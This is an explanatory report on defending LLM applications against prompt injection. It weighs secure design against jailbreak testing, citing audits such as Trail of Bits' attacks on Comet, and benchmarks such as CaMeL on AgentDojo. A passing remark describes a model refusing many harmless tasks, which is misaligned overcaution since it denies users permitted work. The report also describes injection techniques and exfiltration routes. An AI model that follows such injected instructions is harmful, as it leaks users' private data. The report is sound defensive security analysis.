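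A query derived from untrusted text must not contain instructions injected into that text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a doctor and explains it to the patient. If the application removes the patient's message but keeps the summary, an injection may survive in the summary. Removing the summary as well prevents this, but then the explanation cannot refer to what the patient said. The developers could instead record the symptoms in a form without free text, though this would work better for a fever than for an unusual kind of pain.

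In a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine, one model could choose the relevant sections of the official leaflet, and another could summarise them without seeing the question. A user couldn't make the chatbot claim that the drug cures everything, because the second model reads only the leaflet. The user might still get the first model to leave out the section on who shouldn't take the drug. The answer could then be dangerous even if every statement in it was accurate.

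Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most applications to need more than one pattern. A recruitment tool can use map-reduce to rank candidates, with a separate model scoring each CV. If the recruiter then asks why the top candidates ranked highest, giving all their CVs to one model would let an injection in one CV influence what the model writes about the others.

An application can write the explanation using the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model receives only the job advertisement and the recruiter's request, and writes a sentence with a gap, such as "This candidate has ___ more years of experience than the next." Each quarantined model reads one CV and returns the candidate's years of experience. Ordinary code subtracts one number from the other and fills in the gap. A candidate can still get a false number into the sentence, so the recruiter needs to check it against the candidate's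 employment history.

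## Why do these firms put design ahead of jailbreak testing?

A recruitment tool that accepts only a number from each CV is equally protected however an attacker words an injection. The results of jailbreak testing, by contrast, depend on the wordings tried. Testers send a model a large set of hostile inputs, count how many succeed, and run the set again after the client adjusts the system prompt or the filters. The inputs often include prompt injections, so the term "jailbreak testing" covers more than jailbreaks in the strict sense.

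Some clients ask only for jailbreak testing, Rob Ragan of the security testing firm Bishop Fox told Kathryn Shih in *Tales from the Forefront* (Ragan and Shih, 2024). He also described companies putting a lot of effort into lists of forbidden inputs, which he thinks can't succeed because nobody can list every bad interaction. NCC Group complains that many organisations confuse filtering content with designing a secure system, and says its testers regularly find serious vulnerabilities as a result.

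These firms base their case for putting design first on what filters can guarantee, what testers can conclude from a failed attack, which harms matter most and what a client can fix.

### The comparison with web application firewalls

A web application firewall sits in front of a website and blocks requests that resemble known attacks. It can stop many crude attacks and protect a flawed site while the developers fix the code. But an SQL injection that the firewall doesn't recognise will still work until the developers switch to parameterised queries.

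Brauchler compared guardrails to these firewalls by imagining an alternate history of the web. He began it in 1991 because websites were then static pages and the main danger was that someone would alter them. As his imagined web develops, the firewall remains the first and often the only defence, and vulnerabilities persist behind it.

Brauchler says the industry has approached AI in the same way. Filtering a chatbot's language was a reasonable precaution when the chatbot could only produce text, but it is a poor substitute for access controls once the chatbot can read the company's files.

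The comparison with firewalls overstates how easily guardrails can detect attacks. Many web attacks need unusual characters or fragments of code that a firewall can look for, whereas an injected request to forward the sales figures can be an ordinary English sentence. The comparison also misses a reason to use guardrails, because a web developer can repair the flaw behind the firewall, for example with a parameterised query, but language models have no equivalent fix. If a product's model has to read strangers' text and also act on it, guardrails may be the only way to make successful injections rarer.

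How much that helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Capitella's *Spikee*, a January 2025 tutorial from the consultancy now called Reversec, suggests that the application count the attacks its guardrails detect and temporarily suspend a user after too many, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. A filter that misses some attacks can still help limit attempts this way, because the application acts on the ones it catches.

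Suspending accounts works best against attackers who have to use their own. In Capitella's main example, the attacker emails someone else, whose software reads the message, so suspending the user would punish the victim.

### What a failed attack proves

Capitella's example uses a demonstration webmail program, without guardrails, that asks a model to summarise an inbox. One email contains a password reset code. The attacker's email tries to make the model write a summary that would send the code to an outside server. Capitella tested 60 versions of the attack, each with different text around the same malicious instruction, and 19 worked.

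A tester who chose one of those versions at random would have had a 68% chance of seeing the attack fail, though the application was equally vulnerable whichever version they chose. A tester who tried three different versions would still have had a 31% chance of seeing it fail all three times.

Longer tests reduce the doubt slowly. If 300 attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule puts the success rate below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker whose attempts each work 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. So an application could pass all 300 tests even though a patient attacker would probably defeat it in an afternoon.

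Even this calculation overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that the attacker's wordings come from the same pool as the tester's. Capitella warns that a low success rate doesn't make an application secure. Real attackers can use the application's responses to find better wordings, which his tool did not do at the time. SpecterOps' *Jailbreaker* (2026), which introduces another testing tool, describes defenders' frustration when a fix seems to work until a slightly different prompt brings the failure back.

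Failed attacks are still useful for measuring the effect of a change, and Capitella recommends comparing success rates before and after it. A fall from 32% to 2% would matter a great deal if the attacker had only one chance. But the comparison applies only to the attacks tested, whereas a restriction enforced in ordinary code, such as a server's check on the user's session token, holds regardless of the wording that led the model to make the request.

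### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits combined a design review with attack testing when it audited Perplexity's Comet browser in April 2025. It described the audit publicly in February 2026. Comet's sidebar assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would.

The consultants first mapped the two main trust zones. The user's machine holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers host the chat and agent sessions. Next they looked for tools that create paths between the two, such as those for fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the history. They used those paths to work out what an attack could achieve, then looked for ways to make the assistant carry one out.

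They named four techniques, each a way for a hostile web page to present its instructions:

- Summarization instructions pose as directions for summarising the page.
- Fake security mechanisms pose as a safety check, such as a CAPTCHA.
- Fake system instructions imitate messages from the system that runs the assistant.
- Fake user requests imitate messages from the user.

The consultants used these techniques to build five exploits, three of which combined two techniques. In all five, a user asks the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controls. The assistant then opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and sends the user's emails to the attacker's server.

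The five exploits were worded differently but followed the same steps. By the firm's classification, each brings outside text into the chat, then private data, and then sends that data out. Perplexity could have trained the assistant to recognise all five pages, and an attacker could still have stolen the emails with a sixth. Blocking the assistant from opening logged-in accounts while handling an untrusted page would have stopped all five, but it would also have removed some of the convenience people want from an AI browser.

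One of the exploits worked only with the spelling mistakes the consultants had accidentally made in the first version. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. A tester who had spelled everything correctly the first time would have recorded a failed attack and might have moved on.

Trail of Bits concludes that the exploit needs the spelling mistakes. Its post doesn't report how many times the consultants ran each version, and a model can respond differently to the same input, so chance may explain some of the difference. Either way, a single test is a poor guide, because the result depended on a few letters or on chance. The episode also shows a limit of design review, since reviewers could not have predicted from a diagram of Comet that the assistant would treat a correctly spelled message as suspicious and accept a misspelled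 one.

The audit's five recommendations cover both design and testing, including least privilege and regular injection tests. The attacks showed that the assistant would send the emails where the map had shown they could go. A company preparing a launch may find it harder to put off acting on evidence from the attacks than on the map alone. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the post that the work helped to close the gaps before launch and that the firm's threat modelling now informs Perplexity's continuing tests.

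### When the words do the damage

Brauchler told his Black Hat audience in a slide that "reputational risk is not your greatest risk," and put the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a company's assets first. He had opened with test results that included running code inside an internal cloud environment, extracting administrators' passwords through a retrieval system and taking control of administrators' sessions, all more serious than a chatbot swearing at a customer.

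Reversec's testers made a similar choice. The abstract of *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), a 44CON talk about their tool, focuses on concrete results such as stolen data, malicious scripts and unavailable services rather than "unsafe conversations or vague 'AI risk'".

This ranking suits an online pharmacy less well than a company whose chatbot is connected to valuable data. Kroll tested a pharmacy's assistant that uses a database of drug fact sheets to answer questions and cites the relevant sheets. The testers got past its content filter and made it give inaccurate information about drugs. Taking away the assistant's tools would achieve little, because a customer could be harmed by believing a wrong answer. The pharmacy could show passages from the fact sheets instead of generated answers, but someone would still need to test whether the assistant chose the right passages.

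Kroll doesn't say whether an outsider could make the assistant mislead another customer. If customers can only get it to mislead themselves, the danger is smaller, though the pharmacy might still face embarrassment or a legal claim. It would be worse than either case if an ordinary question produced the same wrong answer, and a tester can discover that only by asking many ordinary questions.

Kroll tested a health insurance app whose chatbot went beyond the guidance it was supposed to give. The app could also generate a personalised document containing malicious code, which an attacker might use to steal health data. Proper encoding would fix the second flaw, but testers have to talk to the chatbot to find out where it exceeds its role.

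Other flaws that testers found would also have shown up in a design review. One of Kroll's clients lets customers photograph a receipt to claim a refund. A model checks the claim, and the application either pays at once or sends anything unusual to staff. The testers added text to the image, and the model approved the refund immediately. An architect who imagined an attacker in the model's place would have seen that the attacker could approve refunds. The test added proof that an ordinary customer could do it with an altered image.

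Kroll was more tolerant of a risky design on a telephone support line. The voice agent confirms a caller's identity by asking about past transactions, so it can see those transactions, and it can also reset the account's password. Kroll warned that a successful injection could disclose the transactions and that the agent could hand over the account. Yet Kroll said the design fit the client's tolerance for risk, because human staff had long followed the same process.

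Under NCC Group's stricter rule about the least trusted input, an AI agent should have no more power than a stranger until the caller passes the check. Ordinary code could compare the caller's answers with the records and make the reset available only after a match. Attackers can fool human agents too, but they can't try hundreds of wordings on a whole call centre at once as easily as they can on a model.

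Jailbreak testing matters most to companies that train models, because the model is their product. Trail of Bits offers to measure models' offensive and defensive cyber abilities against those of experts and novices. A model developer can't find out whether its model would help a novice attack a network by limiting the tools in one customer's application. The design-first advice is for the much larger group of companies that build products around somebody else's model.

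### What a client can repair

Most of those companies build their application around an open model or one from a major provider. Ragan therefore finds it more useful to test how the model connects to everything else. One early chatbot that Bishop Fox examined let a user read another person's chat log by changing a session identifier. The developers could fix this flaw completely in their own code.

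Clients have fewer options when a report tells them that the model will produce forbidden text. They can rewrite the prompt, add a filter or change supplier, and then test again. Ragan advises clients to define the tasks a support bot should handle, which is a smaller set, instead of listing everything it mustn't discuss. Questions about sensitive subjects such as refunds can go to the official policy or to a person.

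Lack of control over the model is also a reason to keep testing. A client can't retrain its supplier's model, but the supplier can replace it with a new version. Ragan warns that this may break an application or introduce security problems, so he wants tests of each model version built into the development process. An application designed as if an attacker controls the model's output should lose little security when the model changes. The application's answers could still become less accurate or more offensive, and an earlier design review wouldn't reveal that.

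### Bishop Fox and NVISO on better testing

Bishop Fox's *You're Pen Testing AI Wrong* criticises a common form of jailbreak testing, in which developers check a fixed set of prompts whenever they change the software. The firm thinks this catches obvious problems but misses what an attacker can do over a conversation by changing the tone or apparent purpose of a request. One of its consultants got a model to turn a fire-safety rule for children into advice that adults should play with fire.

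Bishop Fox would base tests on realistic scenarios. Automated tools cover known attacks, while people explore the system and imitate ordinary users and attackers. When a successful attack can't be repeated, the consultants give the client the full transcript and its context, and try to explain why the attack worked. This is more useful than a pass mark because a developer can look for the same weakness elsewhere, though any explanation of why a model did something once is partly guesswork.

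The same article repeats the design-first advice almost word for word, telling companies to treat models as untrusted by default, isolate them from sensitive data and route privileged operations through other software that validates or approves them. But Bishop Fox recommends using a second AI system to review the first one's output, which Brauchler would allow only as an extra layer.

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by Hussein Bahmad, a testing manager there, contrasts testing a model with testing ordinary software. With ordinary software, a tester can specify the correct output for a given input, such as the discount a function should return. But a model summarising a meeting may produce three bullet points on one run and two paragraphs on another, and both can be acceptable. The tester also can't list all the hostile inputs.

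Bahmad describes a chatbot whose developers had forbidden it to reveal its system prompt. They tested it against known jailbreaks, and the results looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the test suite did not include. Bahmad concludes that testers should set limits on behaviour and check those limits, since adding more prompts can never cover everything.

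Code can easily check some limits, such as whether an answer is under a maximum length or a request carries the right user's login. Checking a limit such as "gives no harmful medical advice" requires judgement from a person or another model. Bahmad's approach therefore works best on the parts of a system that the design-first firms would already control with ordinary code.

His sequel on where to place those limits, *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026), explains how thorough testing can miss the real danger. In his example, a team attacks its support bot through the chat window and scans the answers for secrets, and the bot passes every test. An attacker who can edit the bot's knowledge base then adds a document containing a prompt injection. The bot retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question and discloses sensitive identifiers. The team missed this because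 it had tested only the chat input and the bot's answers, not the documents the bot retrieves.

Bahmad says that checks on input, processing and output would have intercepted this attack in three ways, but by his own account the input check would have let it through, because the user's message was innocent. The processing check looks for suspicious instructions in the retrieved document, and the output check looks for secrets in the answer. Both are guardrails too, and an attacker might get around them. For actions with serious consequences, he proposes a firmer protection, an approval step separate from the model.

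### What the firms practise and sell

The disagreement over method is smaller in the firms' actual work. In its client data sheet, *AI & LLM Security Testing*, Bishop Fox asks for architecture diagrams before testing starts. The subjects to discuss include trust boundaries and isolation patterns, including designs with two models. The tests include jailbreak-style attempts to bypass policy, attempts to extract secrets and conventional web application attacks. The sheet lists no separate test for isolation, so how closely the consultants examine it may depend on that first discussion.

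Reversec published working demonstrations of secure designs and also maintains *Spikee*, an attack tool that tests models, applications and guardrails for weaknesses to prompt injection and jailbreaking. Kroll does all its language-model assessments as part of a web application test. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends combining attacks on the AI with conventional application testing.

The firms also sell both kinds of work:

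| Firm | Design work | Attack testing |
|---|---|---|
| NCC Group | Threat modelling of AI systems | AI red teaming; assessment of bias and toxicity |
| Bishop Fox | Architecture reviews | Penetration tests, AI red teaming and continuous testing |
| Trail of Bits | Security threat analysis | AI red teaming |
| Kroll | Advice at the planning stage, including on guardrails | AI security tests, with more than 100 assessments in 2025 |

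NCC Group's list of services, *Build AI Cyber Resilience*, is broader than Brauchler's slides might suggest. It includes a bias and toxicity assessment, which NCC Group promotes by warning that a misaligned system can damage a company's reputation and, in the worst case, endanger consumers' health. NCC Group evidently has, or hopes to have, clients for whom a harmful answer is a serious risk.

Bishop Fox's *AI Penetration Testing* says most organisations benefit from both an architecture review, which checks whether the client has designed and governed the system soundly, and a penetration test, which checks whether the system withstands an attacker. It also recommends continuous testing because AI products change quickly. This reasoning is reasonable, but following it also means buying the service more often.

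A preference for design doesn't obviously bring these firms more money, since most of them would be paid for either design work or testing. A firm can sell more architecture reviews if clients believe that testing can't make them safe, and more continuous testing if clients believe that no test is final. NCC Group ends its article on design principles with an offer of penetration tests and threat modelling, but the services a firm sells don't show why its consultants hold their views.

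Some of the advice also goes against the adviser's interests. Hamiel's first suggestion was to leave the model out, which would give a consultant less to test. Brumley's *AI lectures with Dr Brumley part 3*, published by Bugcrowd, which sells security testing, states that a model can't be trusted to enforce security and that the system around it should do so. The article also advertises Bugcrowd's new automated attack product, so it isn't disinterested, but its main advice is that readers should go to their developers first.

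People who don't sell consulting have reached the same view, including David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Lynch of NVIDIA's internal team. Lynch holds it even though NVIDIA makes a guardrail toolkit and so has more reason than most to recommend filters as the main defence.

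## What evidence is there that the approach works?

Consultants, a government agency and NVIDIA agree on the advice, but their agreement doesn't show that the advice works. The evidence consists of consultants' accounts of their clients, researchers' reasoning about particular designs, and experiments that count how often attacks succeed. The experiments are the most informative, though most test secure designs only against a fixed set of attacks.

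### What NCC Group has published

In the abstract for his Black Hat talk, Brauchler says that his team surveyed "dozens of AI applications" and found designs that completely mitigate injection attacks. He adds that the threat modelling strategies in the talk "have proven to remediate AI-based risks". He is more cautious in his 2024 paper, where he says that splitting work between models "does not universally solve the data-code problem" and that a properly built split limits an attack to the text that users see.

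Brauchler's slides describe serious compromises and explain the designs, but they don't give the results of attacking a product before and after a redesign, so a reader can't tell whether the designs stopped attacks. He also doesn't say how many applications used each design, since the "dozens" he cites are all the applications his team surveyed.

Brauchler told CSO that almost every AI system NCC Group had assessed was vulnerable. This suggests the problem is common among the firm's clients, although companies that pay for a security test aren't a random sample and "vulnerable" can mean minor or severe flaws. The finding provides little evidence of how well the recommended designs work, because that depends on what happens to the clients who adopt them. In the same interview, he said that companies using these controls "can begin to eliminate attack classes", a more modest claim than the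 one in his abstract.

Client confidentiality explains only some of the missing detail, because NCC Group could publish how many products it retested after a redesign, and how many attacks still worked, without identifying its clients.

### Ten designs on paper

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied their six patterns to ten hypothetical applications and assessed the usefulness and security of several designs for each. They reasoned about the designs and did not attack working versions. This is enough to show that a model which never receives an attacker's text can't follow instructions in it, but not to find a programmer's mistakes or measure how many ordinary tasks the finished product would fail.

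Hirschberg (2026) counted eight applications for which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection* concedes that an attacker can still achieve something. For each application, he used the design he considered most constrained among those with a security assessment. He is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents.

| Application | Design | What an attacker may still do |
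|---|---|---|
| File assistant | A separate model for each file, with restricted answers | Get a malicious file moved or copied to the wrong place |
| Database assistant | An isolated environment for running code | Explore that environment and extract data through the analysis |
| Email and calendar assistant | Plan-then-execute or dual LLM | Influence the recipients or contents of emails |
| Customer service chatbot | A list of approved requests | Trigger the wrong approved request |
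| Booking assistant | The user's own permissions | Steer the assistant through hotel descriptions or calendar entries |
| Product recommender | A separate model for each review | Make one review fit every favourable category |
| CV screening | A separate model for each CV | Boost their own ranking or supply false facts |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | Context minimization | Get the chatbot to leave out relevant warnings |
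| Medical diagnosis chatbot | A symptom form without free text | Nothing by injection into the summary |
| Programming agent | A strict technical description of outside code | Get an injection through the conversion, which the researchers consider unlikely |

Hirschberg's count is correct for these designs, but he could have chosen others. For the file assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe an action selector that is "trivially immune" because its model never reads any files. Choosing that design would reduce the count to seven, but the assistant would lose most of its ability to search. Including the programming agent's small remaining risk would raise the count by one. For the booking assistant, the researchers suggest two stricter designs but, as Hirschberg acknowledges, don't assess their security. They don't separately assess the last design for the customer service chatbot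 either.

The weaknesses also vary in severity. A reviewer who gets a review into every favourable category could have done the same by writing a glowing fake review. But an injection that makes the booking assistant reserve an expensive suite could cost the user a lot of money.

Hirschberg concludes that the patterns control which tool an agent calls but not the values it passes to the tool, such as an email's recipient. He points out that checking an address's format can't show whether it is the right address. He therefore recommends comparing each action with the agent's past behaviour, which his company's product does, but he gives no detection rates.

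This describes most of the remaining weaknesses well, but his claim that none of the patterns constrains the values is too strong. Reversec's plan-then-execute program fixes John's address before it reads the calendar, and a model that can answer only true or false can pass on very little of what an attacker chooses.

### What remains in the email assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' email assistant can search a user's messages, summarise them and send replies. Anyone who can email the user or send them a calendar invitation can supply text to the assistant. An attacker might want to steal information, send messages in the user's name or hide an important email.

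The researchers first consider asking the user to approve every consequential action. Even emails to colleagues, which keep information inside the company, would need approval, because an attacker could use the assistant to tell a colleague to ignore a security alert. Reviewing each email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a smartwatch's voice interface. Even a careful user could miss stolen data hidden in a form that doesn't show on the screen.

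The paper then considers having the assistant plan its actions before it reads any email. This makes the assistant only slightly less useful, because an email's contents should rarely determine what it does next. How much protection this provides depends on the request.

If the user asks for the status of Project A, the plan is to search and summarise. An injection can falsify the summary but can't add a step that sends an email. If the user asks the assistant to reply with whatever information a sender has requested, the plan already includes searching the user's mail and writing to that sender, so a hostile sender can get the assistant to look for extra information and hide it in the reply.

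A quarantined model doesn't solve this either, because it would write the reply after reading both the hostile email and the private information, as in Dongol's example. A developer could combine a fixed plan that rules out deletions, code that strips hidden characters and a review screen that shows the user the text. The user would still have to notice a visible sentence that reveals too much.

### CaMeL with and without its rules

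Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the closest experimental test of what the consultancies recommend, because it combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. It adds an interpreter that runs the privileged model's program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the developer's rules before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can still change a value, so the rules limit what the program can do with it. For example, a rule might forbid emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

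Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. To measure security, they insert injections that pursue 35 different goals. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL prevented every attack it was designed to stop, but used nearly three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters.

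*The LLMbda Calculus* reports a less favourable result from AgentDojo's banking tasks. The researchers ran CaMeL on 16 ordinary tasks, three times each, with its rules on and with them off. They also ran the tasks with injections present, though some of those runs did not finish.

| Model | CaMeL's rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
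| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Even with the rules off, only five attacks succeeded in 622 finished runs. In about two-thirds of the pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the program for the ordinary task would never include. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no step for sending money. Separating the models is enough to stop such an attack, however the attacker words it.

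With the rules off, the separation could fail when the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model sometimes wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave the file's author the control that the separation was supposed to prevent.

The rules blocked the remaining attacks but also nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the payment details come from an untrusted source whether the bill is genuine or fraudulent. A rule based only on the source must therefore allow both payments or refuse both.

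One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was a case like this, which its creators had excluded from the attacks it was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as following an injected instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a rival agent that may approve some uses of untrusted data in advance. The agent completed 36 of the 48 ordinary tasks with GPT-5.2. Only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models, both involving a fraudulent payment request in a file.

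The 77% and 37.5% completion rates come from different models and different sets of tasks. With only 16 banking tasks, the lower figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. The researchers also had a competing design to promote. But they cite another comparison in which CaMeL completed only 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its rules on, so strict rules may lower completion rates by more than a few points.

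*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies flaws in how CaMeL tracks private information. For example, CaMeL tries again when a program fails, but its tracking doesn't cover the code that starts the new attempt. Whether a rule blocked the first attempt can therefore reveal something about the private data, and repeated attempts can reveal more. The benchmark results don't show how often an attacker could exploit this in practice.

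### Tests with several agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent. They tested each model on 949 attacks with no special protection, with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and with a version of CaMeL that also protects messages between agents. One of the researchers had helped create CaMeL. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

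| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past the separate copies of CaMeL all worked because one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. The extended version keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of the message.

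Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's optional rules about data, so these results mainly measure the effect of separation. Separation still reduced usefulness. On another benchmark, of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Protecting the messages lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

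Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) reports that Jacob and colleagues' method of passing only restricted types of data between agents greatly reduced successful injections. But developers have to fit the method to each application, which makes it harder to adopt than a filter they can buy.

### Guardrails against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, including special prompts, additional model training and filters. The tests were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew about the defense and revised the attack according to the results. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero.

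| Defense | Type | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate the task from outside data | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

The filters did little better. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together found a successful attack in every scenario. In a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants succeeded in all of them.

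The automated attackers had large computing budgets and used the filters' confidence scores to improve their attempts. A stranger sending one email has neither advantage, so these results don't predict how often ordinary attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited layer of protection against less sophisticated attackers. But the results support Brauchler's warning that a determined attacker will get past a guardrail, and they show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be badly misleading.

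Reliance on fixed attacks also weakens the evidence for secure designs. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested most systems like CaMeL only on such attacks and should not be confident in them until they have tried adaptive ones. Five of CaMeL's creators helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, but CaMeL was not among the 12 defenses they attacked. Guardrails have faced much harder tests than secure designs, so the comparison between them is uneven.

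Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. With a small open model, Progent reduced the average success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, so knowing about the defense did not help the attacker. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they used one attack template and one fairly weak model, and did not try the more powerful automated methods that had defeated many guardrails.

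Secure designs should hold up better because rewording an email can't add a step to a program the agent has already written. Adaptive tests would still be valuable because an attacker can look for programming mistakes or manipulate the values in permitted steps.

### Does a low success rate change the advice?

Some recent models resist the standard attacks well without any special design. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the Gemini models tested are from a much older generation.

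A model can follow few injections for reasons other than recognising attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed few, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attackers' requests. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as evidence of general immunity, since attacks have succeeded against every leading model covered by larger adaptive tests.

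Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from adaptive tests of prompt injection against coding agents. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 99% of cases within a hundred attempts. Instead, 37% of cases withstood all hundred, which suggests that some were much harder than others. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate as if all cases were equally hard can therefore overstate the risk, but the single-attempt rate alone would have greatly understated it.

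The expected loss is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the loss from each success. None of the 949 attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who reached 100,000 users' assistants would succeed about 400 times. The total loss would be $8,000 if each success wasted $20, but few companies would accept the risk if each exposed a customer's medical records.

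Last month's average success rate for attacks can also mislead when many customers use the same assistant, because a new injection that works against one customer may work against thousands before the developer responds. A spending limit enforced by the server would still cap the loss from each account.

Not every product necessarily needs something like CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test without it, and on the professional tasks CaMeL noticeably reduced what the strongest models could do. A company might reasonably do without it for an assistant that drafts internal notes and can't send them. Other parts of the consultancies' advice limit what a product can do much less. For example, that assistant could still draft notes with read-only access, which would protect the original files even if the model failed to resist an injection.

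## Where does the approach fall short for agents?

An assistant that drafts notes can do almost all of its work with a read-only login. It's harder to restrict an agent that manages somebody's email, because the agent has to read messages from strangers, search its owner's old correspondence and send replies. An attacker can exploit that combination, but it's also what the owner wants from the product.

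Some people who recommend isolation have admitted that it makes models less useful. Brauchler wrote in 2024 that in the best design, a model takes text from a user, returns an answer and can reach nothing else. He called this "limited in utility and unlikely to persist", since developers were already connecting models to plug-ins and document searches. According to the news site The Record, David C mentioned a possible fix whose author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

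### Counting an agent's powers

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test. An agent is open to data theft if it combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked in this way since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route attackers used to send data out.

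The approach requires somebody to control the whole product. Many people now assemble their own agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. If a user adds one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, neither tool's maker can prevent the combination. Simon Willison says that the published design patterns are meant for developers and don't help these users, who can only avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

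Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and widens the last item to include making changes as well as sending information out. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window. If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should use another reliable check.

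Meta works through three imaginary agents:

| Agent | What it keeps | How Meta restricts the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web research assistant | Web pages, and the freedom to fill in forms and send requests anywhere | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
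| Internal programming agent | Production systems and the power to change them | A filter admits text according to who wrote it, and staff review anything the filter wrongly blocks |

The approach is harder to apply to email. Meta suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could also work without access to real private data, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. None of these options suits a shop that wants an agent to answer new customers overnight, because the customers are strangers, the answers depend on order records, and nobody is awake to check the drafts.

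Meta allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally for the rest of the session before it opens the company's internal systems. Any injection from the web is still in the context window, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads. It also can't go back online to check a detail without starting a new session.

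Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because his own test covered only data theft, and an attacker can do worse than steal data. Posting as simonw in an online discussion of his article, he then said that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark the combination of reading untrusted text and being able to change things as safe. An agent that does both may cause harm even if it has no private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and updates a public help page has no secrets to leak, but a commenter could get it to publish a dangerous instruction.

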